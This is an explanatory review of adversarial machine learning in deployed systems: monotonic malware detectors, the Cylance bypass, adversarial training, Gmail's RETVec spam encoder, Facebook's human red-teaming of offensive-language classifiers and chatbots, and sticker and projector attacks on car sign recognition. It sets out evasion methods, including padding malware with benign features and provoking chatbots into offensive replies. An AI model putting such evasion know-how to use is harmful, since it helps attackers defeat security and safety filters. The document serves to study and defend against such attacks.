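An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly without spoiling the picture, but changing one byte of a program will probably break it unless the attacker also adjusts everything that depends on that byte. Malware authors therefore prefer to add things the program never uses, such as extra code, extra libraries or text at the end of the file. They can also move code around or swap instructions for equivalent ones. Removing something is riskier because the malware may need it.

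Many detectors classify a program from a list of features, such as the libraries it imports and the files it opens, rather than from the file itself. An attacker can compute which changes to that list would fool the classifier, but no general method turns an altered list back into a working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) therefore defines attacks in the "problem space", meaning attacks on the programs themselves. Such an attack has to use changes that are available to the attacker, preserve the malware's behaviour, survive any clean-up the defender does before classification, and produce a program that looks plausible. These four constraints limit the attacker as the perturbation budget does in attacks on images.

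### Monotonic classifiers

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, noticed that attackers can change many features easily in one direction only. A malware author can import an extra library in moments, but dropping one that the malware uses means finding another way to do the same job. The team, based at the University of California, Berkeley, built a classifier to exploit this. They call a classifier *f* monotonic if

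$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

Here *x* and *x′* are two lists of feature values, and *x* ≤ *x′* means that each value in *x′* is at least as high as the matching value in *x*. An output of 1 means "malware". If the attacker can only raise feature values, a file that the classifier flags will stay flagged.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a file's features and blocks any file that scores above 3. A malicious program adds itself to the list of software that starts with Windows (+2.0), injects code into another process (+1.5) and hides its contents with a packing tool (+1.0). It scores 4.5, so the detector blocks it. The attacker then adds four unused libraries that are common in clean software, each with a weight of −0.5. The score drops to 2.5, so the detector allows the file.

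A monotonic detector of this kind has no negative weights. Each of the four libraries gets a weight of zero, or a positive weight if it is more common in malware, so adding them leaves the score at 4.5 or raises it. Adding more libraries cannot lower the score either, even if the attacker knows every weight.

The same arithmetic shows the drawback of a monotonic detector. A legitimate remote-support tool might also start with Windows, inject code and use a packer. An ordinary detector can subtract 2.0 for the tool's bundled clean libraries and let it run. A monotonic detector gives both the tool and the malware a score of 4.5, so the detector's developer has to block both or neither.

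Incer and colleagues reduced this drawback by choosing and rewriting features. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories from an earlier detector, dropping network addresses, for instance, because an attacker can move to another server. They turned the number of opened files into a series of yes-or-no features such as "at least 32", which extra activity can switch on but not off. They also reversed the features for digital signatures, so that each one is 1 when a particular trusted company has *not* signed the file. They assumed that an attacker can remove a signature but cannot get one from Microsoft or Dell. A monotonic model can therefore use evidence that a file is harmless, provided that attackers cannot fake it.

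They tested the method on 1.1 million Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They trained on files from before a given date, tested on files from just after it, and repeated this for five dates. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier caught 61.9% of the malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier.

Incer and colleagues also tried blocking a file if either classifier flagged it. With stricter thresholds to hold false positives at 1%, the pair caught 73% of the malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and no permitted change could have hidden those files. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, and an attacker could have hidden them. Incer and colleagues ran no attacks. They did not need to test additions, because the guarantee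 against those follows from the definition of a monotonic classifier. But the guarantee is only as reliable as their judgment of what attackers can easily change.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, from the same year, proposed using the idea in detectors that watch a program while it runs. Each new line in the activity log can only raise the program's score, so harmless-looking activity cannot lower it.

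### Monotonic models in Defender

In a July 2019 post on its security blog, Microsoft credited the Berkeley paper and said it had put its first monotonic models into Defender's cloud service in late 2018, less than a year after the paper came out. These were logistic regression models, which add up weighted features much as in the example above. By the time of the post, Microsoft was running three, each for a different attack scenario. One was blocking malware that nothing else in the system caught, on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

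This count comes from real attacks on a product in use, and none of the image work produced one like it. Microsoft also had every opportunity to notice if the method was useless. But the count is Microsoft's own, and the post gives neither the false positives nor the total number of blocked attacks. It also doesn't separate files that attackers had padded with clean features from malware that the other models happened to miss. Any model that weights features differently from the rest will catch some extra malware, even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

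Microsoft acknowledged that its monotonic models caught less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it ran both. In a June 2019 overview, it listed the monotonic models as one part of one of its several cloud engines. Microsoft's page about its ML.NET software describes a further layer of models that combine the verdicts of the individual classifiers, and says the company retrained its models daily.

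The guarantee depends on how the verdicts are combined. Under the Berkeley rule, a file is blocked if either classifier flags it, so the guarantee covers the whole system. If another model combines all the scores instead, added clean features can still lower the ordinary scores and perhaps the final one. Microsoft's claim that one monotonic model blocked malware by itself suggests that its verdict was often enough to block a file, but the company did not publish its rule for combining verdicts.

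Microsoft and the Berkeley team also treated signatures differently. Microsoft's monotonic models ignored certificates because criminals were impersonating real businesses to obtain them from the issuing authorities. The post gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware with a valid certificate that attackers used against industrial companies in early 2019. Incer and colleagues trusted only signers on a list they had checked by hand, so a certificate stolen from a listed company could have helped an attacker evade their model, but one issued in the name of an obscure business would not have.

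Part of Defender's resistance came from running its classifiers in the cloud rather than from its monotonic models. Attackers could not buy a copy and test against it in private, so they had to send their attempts to Microsoft, which could watch and respond.

### The Cylance bypass and the evasion contests

Cylance's PROTECT, a competing antivirus program, classified files with a neural network that had no such restriction. In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found that the network was strongly biased towards classifying a particular video game as safe, and that adding text from the game to a malicious file made the file look harmless. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

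SC Media reported that Cylance had put the game's files on a list of approved software, perhaps because the detector kept flagging them by mistake, and this apparently caused the bias. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal" and measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. Even 50% is high for an attack that didn't require rewriting the malware.

Cylance issued a patch three days after learning of the problem. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the changes in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The center expected the patch to stop the reported attack and make similar ones harder, but thought the remaining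 features could almost certainly still be tampered with. It advised vendors to keep using traditional detection methods as well.

Microsoft's post described the same kind of attack and said that its monotonic models were key to preventing it. For those models, the claim follows mathematically, because adding text from a game can't lower a file's score. Microsoft didn't report running the attack against Defender as a whole.

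Contests have produced less evidence about malware than about images. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) applied a combination of defences, including min-max adversarial training, to a 2019 challenge run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. On a separate set of Android apps, the same framework averaged 98.49% accuracy under attack, but the attacker knew only part of the defence and the defender knew something about the attack, conditions that favour the defender. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, cites a paper by the winning attackers in a 2020 challenge, who used XOR, one of the most basic ways to encode data. Encoding can hide the malicious features themselves, and a monotonic model has no guarantee against that.

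### Adversarial training on malware

The simplest version of adversarial training is to collect files that got past the detector, label them as malware and train again. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) tested this against an attacker that was also a neural network. The retrained detector caught 100% of the old evasive samples. Then the attacker retrained too, in much less time than its first training took, and the detector caught none of its new samples.

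Lucas and colleagues followed the MIT group's procedure more closely, generating new attacks against the current model throughout training. They trained MalConv, a detector that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. One attack moves code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, another rewrites instructions in place, and a third appends bytes to the end of the file.

Computing time nearly ruled out the experiment. One pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years with the original version of the rewriting attack. The team sped up the code, cut each attack from 200 rounds to ten or fewer, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers. A pass then took one to ten days. The final tests still allowed the attacker 200 rounds and full knowledge of the trained model.

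| MalConv | Moving code | Rewriting instructions | Appending bytes | Malware detected at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Best result from training on the same attack | 5% | 6% | 30% | 90–95% |
| Training on all three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. The gains are large and come from attacks guided by the defended model's own gradients, although the team attacked only 100 malicious files. Random changes were a poor substitute, as random noise had been for images. Training on randomly moved code reduced the guided attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%.

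Training on more aggressive attacks could make the detector worse at catching ordinary malware. When the team included attacks that appended up to 5% of a file's size, detection fell from 96% to 17%. The model trained on all three attacks was partly protected against changes left out of its training, such as renamed sections. Its robust accuracy against them was 49%, compared with 23% for the original model.

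In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training against one attack can give almost no protection against another. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors, which took over six months. One neural network, trained on a realistic attack that uses full knowledge of the model, gained 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, a realistic attack that needs no such knowledge.

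Training on an older attack, which changes the feature list without checking that a working app could have those features, gave 59.3% and 48.4%. This is surprising because *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had found almost no benefit from such unrealistic examples. Training on them raised accuracy under a realistic malware attack only from 76.3% to 76.8%, while training on the realistic attack raised it to 95.2%. However, the model that reached 95.2% was tested on the same attack it had trained on, and the result from Bostani and colleagues suggests that this explains much of its success. They conclude that the value of realistic examples depends on the classifier and the features.

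The loss on clean files varied just as much. In the Android study, a linear classifier's F1 score fell from 86.1% to 72.6% under the heaviest training, while neural networks lost little or nothing. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Training on realistic attacks lowered this score less, but training a neural network on one such attack took around 15 hours per pass through the data. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* addresses the same problem of slow training for Windows files, where an earlier shortcut had been fast but far less effective.

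### Restricting the model or retraining it

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *More Is Never Less*. They tested 12 published detectors and several of their own designs on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then gave it 400 newly labelled apps a month until the end of 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app, but could not remove anything.

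With full knowledge of the model, the attacker evaded 11 of the 12 published detectors, in most cases with every piece of malware they had caught. The attacker never evaded the twelfth, MonoGBT, which uses the Berkeley method, or any other monotonic design.

In a second test, the attacker altered all the malware from January 2022 onward, and the detector's monthly training updates included the altered apps. This is a weak form of adversarial training, with new attacks each month instead of at every training step.

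| Detector | F1 without attacks | Evasion without retraining on attacks | Evasion with retraining | F1 with retraining, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (ordinary decision trees) | 38.1% | 100% | 80.7% | 9.1% |
| MonoGBT (monotonic decision trees) | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% |
| DRMD (best published detector on clean apps) | 43.6% | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| New design, unrestricted | 48.1% | 96.5% | 24.5% | 36.7% |
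| MalSets (new design, monotonic) | 38.4% | 0% | 0% | 38.4% |

The F1 scores are low partly because malware made up only about a tenth of the apps and kept changing after 2021. The last column shows that MonoGBT easily beat ordinary decision trees under attack. Surprisingly, DRMD did better still, even though attackers evaded it a quarter of the time. A detector that nobody can evade is of limited use if it misses too much malware or raises too many false alarms when it isn't under attack.

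MalSets, the researchers' own detector, closes that gap by changing how the evidence is combined. Most detectors sum it, which lets many slightly reassuring features outweigh an alarming one. MalSets converts each feature *s* of an app into 200 numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position:

$$r_j = \max_{s} \phi_j(s), \qquad \text{score} = b + \sum_j w_j r_j, \quad w_j \ge 0$$

An added feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, and no weight *w* is negative, so adding features cannot lower the score. MalSets also reads features as text, so it can use ones that did not exist when it was trained. This is particularly helpful for a monotonic model, which must score a harmless app at least as high as a piece of malware if the app has all the malware's features. When only the usual fixed list of 10,000 features was considered, 32% of the malware had such a harmless match.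 When every feature was included, 3% did.

MalSets still lost 20% of its F1 score to the restriction, while monotonic versions of three older designs lost between 23% and 65%. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, but they flagged up to 2% of the clean files, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary network. That rate is too high for a company that scans millions of documents a day.

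The loss may be due more to the features than to monotonic models as such. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one that works on suitably processed features, with the same accuracy. The proof doesn't supply those features, and some common ones, such as histograms, are not monotonic. Still, the result means better features could reduce the loss further, as they did for MalSets.

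For attacks that only add content, the structural guarantee has moved into industry more successfully than adversarial training. It reached a major product within a year, needs no attacks to train on, and holds even for additions that nobody has thought of yet. Adversarial training protected well against familiar attacks, but its protection against others was unpredictable. Neither of the university teams, Lucas and colleagues and Bostani and colleagues, reports that a company used its models. Microsoft could tolerate the monotonic models' loss of accuracy because it ran them beside ordinary models, which remained open to attack.

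The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features. Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they describe removing those features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Adversarial training can still help against some changes of this kind. The rewriting attack in the Windows study altered existing code instead of adding to it, and training cut its success rate from 26% to 6%.

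## Spam and abuse filters at Google and Facebook

By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their emails, much as malware authors pad their files with harmless content. They also broke up suspicious words with punctuation, and changed methods whenever the filters caught up. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), ten years before the fast gradient sign method. Google and Facebook later built filters with such opponents in mind. Google changed how its spam filter processes words, while Facebook paid people to attack its classifiers and retrained them on the attacks that worked.

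### Spam as a game

Dalvi and colleagues, at the University of Washington, started from naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. Like Microsoft's logistic regression models, it adds up weights, and each word's weight depends on how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Each change to an email carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that bring the sum of the weights below the threshold for blocking. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for getting an email through and lost one for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss, and this limit serves as a perturbation budget.

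A filter that expects this can work backwards from the email it receives:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here *x′* is the email that arrives, and *A(x)* is what the spammer would send in place of an original email *x*. The sum covers every original that the spammer would turn into *x′*. Suppose an advert for pills arrives with just enough linguistics terms to bring its score below the threshold. Few spammers would write that email from scratch, but many would write the plain advert, and adding those terms is the easiest way to disguise it. The filter therefore includes the probability of the plain advert when it calculates the probability of the disguised one.

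The test data came from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails:

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by new filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all the spam, while the new filter reduced misses to their pre-attack level. The new filter also blocked no legitimate emails in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer would have disguised an advert, so an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

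These results assume, in the defender's favour, that the filter knows the spammer's costs and exact method and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to a different assumption, that the spammer knows everything about the filter, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to attack it.

When Dalvi and colleagues let both the spammer and the filter keep adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The filter began treating the words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the filter no longer treated those words as signs of spam, the spammer used them again.

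### How RETVec reads altered words

Spammers also alter the words themselves, for instance with invisible characters or with letters from other alphabets that look the same. University researchers had automated some of this with DeepWordBug (2018) and TextBugger (2019), which search for small spelling changes that make a classifier fail. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) proposed defending against such changes by recognising the misspelled words.

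Such changes work because most text models rely on a fixed vocabulary of words or fragments. If a spammer writes "fr3e" for "free", the model receives unfamiliar fragments instead of a word it has learned. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the vocabulary. All five researchers worked at Google, and one, Alexey Kurakin, had led the company's 2016 experiments with adversarial training on ImageNet.

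RETVec turns each word into 256 numbers:

1. It takes up to 16 characters of the word and looks up the number of each in Unicode, the international standard for characters.
2. It writes each number as 24 binary digits, so that the word becomes 384 zeros and ones. Every character has a number, so no word is unreadable.
3. A small network with about 230,000 parameters compresses these digits into 256 numbers, which the spam filter receives in place of the word.

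Letters that look alike can have very different binary codes. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 in Unicode, or 1100001 in binary, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1072, or 10000110000. The small network has to learn that they are interchangeable.

Its training data came from word lists in 157 languages, plus some random strings. Bursztein and colleagues made 20 versions of each word and altered 16 of them, with up to four random deletions, insertions, substitutions or swaps. Each training batch contains two versions of every word in it. For each version *i*, the training reduces a loss of this form:

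$$\frac{1}{4}\log\Big[1+\sum_{k\in P_i} e^{-4(S_{ik}-0.5)}\Big]+\frac{1}{40}\log\Big[1+\sum_{k\in N_i} e^{40(S_{ik}-0.5)}\Big]$$

*S<sub>ik</sub>* measures how similar the network's outputs are for *i* and *k*. *P<sub>i</sub>* contains the other version of the same word, and *N<sub>i</sub>* contains the different words. The first term pulls "free" and "fr3e" together, and the second pushes "free" and "tree" apart. A single different word with a similarity of 0.7 adds about 0.2 to the loss, while one with 0.3 adds almost nothing, so training concentrates on words that the network confuses.

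This differs from adversarial training because the changes are random, and nobody searches for the ones that fool the model. A test on sorting news articles by topic shows how much that matters:

| How the classifier reads text | Success rate of attacks that search for damaging changes | Accuracy with a random error in every word |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (a common vocabulary of fragments) | 71.3% | 51.5% |
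| fastText (word vectors built from fragments) | 56.3% | 59.7% |
| RETVec's binary digits alone | 45.6% | 68.5% |
| RETVec with its trained network | 44.8% | 81.2% |

Training on random changes raised accuracy against random errors by almost 13 points but lowered the success rate of guided attacks by less than one point. Most of the resistance to guided attacks came from the encoding. The attack figures are for one type of classifier. The training helped more in two other types, mainly against the weakest of the three attacks. TextBugger still succeeded 68% of the time against the full version in the table.

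### What Gmail gained

Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, by 83%.

Bursztein and colleagues explain that the 38% figure is the share of spam missed by the earlier version that the new filter caught. At a fixed false positive rate of 0.80%, the share of all spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. These figures imply that the old version missed about 13 spam messages in every 1,000 and the new one about 8. That is a useful gain at Gmail's scale, though readers who see only "38%" might expect a much larger one. The model is also only one of Gmail's protections, which Google had earlier said together block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

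The researchers made a good comparison by training one of Gmail's spam models twice, once with SentencePiece and once with RETVec, and keeping everything else the same. They then tested both versions on internal production data, which includes spam from people who were trying to get past Gmail. No laboratory attack can fully imitate such spam. But the spammers were writing against earlier filters, so the test was static. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports whether the gain lasted once spammers could respond to the new filter.

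Robustness probably explains only part of the gain. On four public datasets with no added errors, classifiers using RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for those using SentencePiece. The differences were largest on the two multilingual datasets. Gmail handles mail in many languages, so RETVec may also have helped it classify ordinary messages. Google did not report separate results for altered and unaltered spam, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from robustness.

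RETVec also reduced the computation Google's spam filter needed, a benefit that has little to do with robustness. It needs no large vocabulary table, and it let Google use a smaller model and move some of the work off the TPUs. This saving may have mattered as much to the company as the extra spam caught. Unlike RETVec, adversarial training usually increases a developer's computing costs.

Google has since also turned to larger models, and in 2024 it began protecting Gmail with a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Chat assistants have not adopted RETVec. Its output is 256 numbers that a model cannot easily turn back into words, and Bursztein and colleagues' early attempts to generate text with it were inconclusive.

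### Build it, break it, fix it

At Facebook, people acted as the attackers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier for offensive language on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then paid online workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on them and had the workers attack the new version.

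Workers could score up to five points in a session, with two attempts at each point. The first three rounds used single messages, and in the fourth the task was to write offensive replies within a conversation.

| Round | Classifier under attack | Workers' average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 |
| 2 | Retrained once | 2.56 |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 1.60 |
| 4, with conversations | Retrained three times | 2.89 |

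The test was adaptive because the workers could see each verdict and adjust their next attempt. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest version. This added requirement hardly affected the scores, because only about 1% of messages fooled the newest version but not the original.

Swear words appeared in 18% of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat, but in about 1% of the successful messages from the third round. Workers instead relied more on negation, figures of speech and factual knowledge that the classifier lacked.

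The control was a classifier retrained on the 3,000 messages that were not written to fool a classifier. It reached an F1 score of 41.8% on the attacks from the first three rounds, compared with 67.6% for the classifier retrained on attacks. Both were retrained on the same amount of data, so the higher score came from using attacks.

The retraining made the classifier worse on ordinary Wikipedia comments, lowering its F1 score from 83.3% to 78.0%. It found slightly more of the offensive comments but also flagged more inoffensive ones, so the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%.

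The fourth round undid part of the progress by changing the threat model to include messages that are harmful only in context. Encouragement is harmless on its own but cruel as a reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves, and a classifier trained only on single messages could not learn this.

### Attacking the chatbot

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, paid workers to attack chatbots instead of a classifier. The workers tried to draw offensive replies from the bots in conversations of 14 turns. The team collected 5,784 conversations, trained a new classifier on most of them, and used it as a filter around BlenderBot, Facebook's research chatbot. If the classifier flags either the user's message or the bot's draft reply, the bot proposes a different, randomly chosen topic.

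| Filter around BlenderBot | Safe replies in 180 hostile conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% |
| Newer network, trained on the same data | 87.2% |
| Newer, larger network, trained also on attacks against chatbots | 94.4% |

The new attacks account for at most seven of the 16 points gained since 2019, or 13 conversations out of 180. A better underlying network accounts for the rest. The final filter also interfered less in friendly conversations, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 4.9% for the 2019 classifier. Users found the filtered bot about as engaging as the unfiltered one.

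The team also tried to train the chatbot itself to change the subject by rewriting its training examples wherever a classifier found something offensive. This version needed no filter but gave safe replies at most 78.3% of the time.

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the published conference version, explains that the 180 conversations stay fixed so that every model faces the same test. The 94.4% therefore measures performance against fixed attacks that workers had written against other bots. The workers got better at provoking bad replies as a conversation went on and as they gained experience, so people attacking the finished system directly would probably have succeeded more often.

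Human raters judged the replies, which is slow but hard to avoid because automated tools can disagree. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), one tool flagged 11% of a small BlenderBot model's replies to hostile messages, and another flagged 19% of the same replies.

### BlenderBot meets the public

In August 2022, the company, by then renamed Meta, put a much larger chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, whose builders included several people from the earlier safety work. The chatbot ran with a safety classifier, so the general approach was now in public use, and unpaid users could attack the system.

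Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from roughly the first three months of Meta's public chatbot, BlenderBot 3. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter qualified. Paid raters judged a sample of the bot's replies and found 0.6% inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones.

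The 2020 test used conversations chosen for their difficulty, so its 5.6% failure rate is not directly comparable with these far better rates. There was also no unfiltered BlenderBot 3 for comparison, so the figures do not measure the classifier's contribution. Because the classifier also sorted the conversations, some attacks it missed may have ended up in the standard group.

Meta then used the public's conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Real users supply attacks that paid workers might never think of, but their labels are unreliable. When raters reviewed replies that users had marked as inappropriate, they judged 46% of them to be good. Xu and colleagues therefore used the raters' judgments to train a separate model that scores replies, and trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.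 A good reply also had to make sense and stay on topic, so the increase is mostly evidence of a better chatbot overall, although the new version also gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

Meta moved from BlenderBot to assistants built on its Llama models but kept the idea of a separate filter. In December 2023 it released Llama Guard, a classifier that checks both users' messages and a model's replies, and a fourth version followed in 2025. Paying people to attack models is slow and expensive, so companies such as OpenAI now train models to do much of that work.

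## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Many cars use a camera to read road signs and show the driver the speed limit. In some models, the cruise control can also adopt that limit. The camera feeds a neural network of the same general kind as the image classifiers at Google and Facebook, and anyone with a printer can alter a sign. No car maker or supplier has publicly documented using adversarial training for sign recognition, although it seems an obvious use. Even so, academic attacks succeeded much less often than expected in the first large-scale test on commercial cars, probably in part because the cars keep detected signs in memory.

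### Stickers on a stop sign

Someone altering a digital photograph can shift every pixel slightly, but changes to a road sign can't extend to the background and must be strong enough for a camera to register. Printers also reproduce colours inexactly, and the sign looks different from each distance and angle as a car approaches.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, confined their changes to visible patches that look like ordinary graffiti. They searched for a single design that would fool a classifier on average across many views of the sign. Their threat model restricts where the attacker can make changes more than how large the changes can be. Robustness to changes of at most a small ε per pixel, which most image research measures, may therefore not protect against stickers.

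Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier trained on American signs misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph taken from a fixed position, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled while a car drove towards it at up to 20 mph. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, misclassified a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit 80 sign in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

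The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame just as it had when they designed the stickers. With looser, partly random cropping, the intended misreading occurred only about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

No one crops a car's camera images to the sign, so the car needs an object detector, a program that finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that such signs did not fool the usual detectors. By the end of that year, Eykholt and colleagues had reported an improved attack that fooled one detector.

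Researchers still test many new attacks on models like these. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used the same American and German sign collections as the 2017 work. The physical test in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used signs that were much smaller than real ones, printed on A4 paper, and research classifiers rather than a car.

### Attacks on Mobileye and Tesla systems

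*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving, though they were made without access to the system's model. The researchers described this as the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classifier.

*MobilBye* (2019) demonstrated a simpler attack, using a projector to show false signs to a driver-assistance camera from Mobileye, a large supplier owned by Intel. The system accepted them. Adversarial training would probably do little against this attack, because a projected sign can look just like a real one, so the network labels the image correctly.

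*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, concerned windscreen wipers and lane markings, although it is often mentioned alongside the sign attacks. The lab started a Tesla's automatic wipers in dry conditions by showing an image on a television screen in front of the car. It also hid a lane marking from Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them.

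Making the car detect a lane that did not exist was easier. A few small stickers at a junction led it towards the lane for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

The security company McAfee published the best-known attack on speed-limit signs in 2020. Its researchers started with a webcam and their own classifier, much as academics do. Stickers in random places had little effect on the classifier, and fooling it took several stickers in particular positions. The researchers then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas with an older Mobileye camera, the EyeQ3, and almost immediately got one to misread a 35 mph limit as 85.

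The researchers removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. It still worked when the only alteration left was one short strip of black tape. With a particular cruise-control feature on, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The product was thus easier to fool than the laboratory model, so a risk estimate based on the webcam classifier would have been too low. Even so, McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists, according to Fortune (2020).

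McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear susceptible, though McAfee called its testing very limited. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and, at the time, did not seem to read traffic signs at all, so they were immune to the tape without any defence.

### The test of top-selling brands

These demonstrations each covered one or two systems, and researchers tend to publish the attacks that work. UC Irvine (2025) announced the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer car brands. Ningfei Wang, then a doctoral student there, led the study, which applied three representative attack designs from earlier research as multicoloured stickers.

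The stickers hid real signs from some cars and made other cars detect signs that did not exist. But overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the team had expected. UC Irvine's press release leaves out the low overall success rate and quotes co-author Alfred Chen on hazards that could become "a matter of life and death".

One likely reason for the low rate is that car companies keep their models secret, so attackers have to design their stickers on other models that they can study. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack that makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. In simulation, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, but only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on seven others.

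### How a memory for signs changes an attack

The Irvine team identified another potential major factor, which it called spatial memorization. Many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory even if it is no longer in the camera's view. This is useful in ordinary driving because a lorry can block a sign that still applies.

Simple arithmetic shows what the memory does to an attack. Suppose the camera gets *n* looks at a sign, the attack succeeds on each look with probability *p*, and a single detection is enough to store the sign. If the looks are independent, then

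$$P(\text{hiding a real sign}) = p^{\,n}, \qquad P(\text{faking a sign}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker must succeed on every look to hide a sign from the car, but only once to fake one. Over 20 looks, an attack that works on 90% of looks hides the sign in only 12% of approaches, while a fake-sign attack that works on 10% of looks puts a false sign into the car's memory in 88%.

Real video frames are not independent because they resemble one another, and a product may require several detections before it stores a sign. Both facts would change the figures, but hiding a sign would still be harder than faking one. The Irvine team devised new success measures that account for this memory, and some of its findings contradict claims in earlier papers.

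In their 2017 work on stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and an attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would easily win that vote. If the car instead remembers the signs it detects, one correct reading among the remaining frames could be enough to register the stop sign, although the car might also register the false speed limit.

Wang said that the memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". Ma, Wang, Chen and colleagues later tested fake signs on cars from two leading brands. They used a text-to-image model to make pictures that look like adverts or street art but register as signs. They drove past ten times in each scenario, moving the car away from the site between runs to clear its memory. A false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

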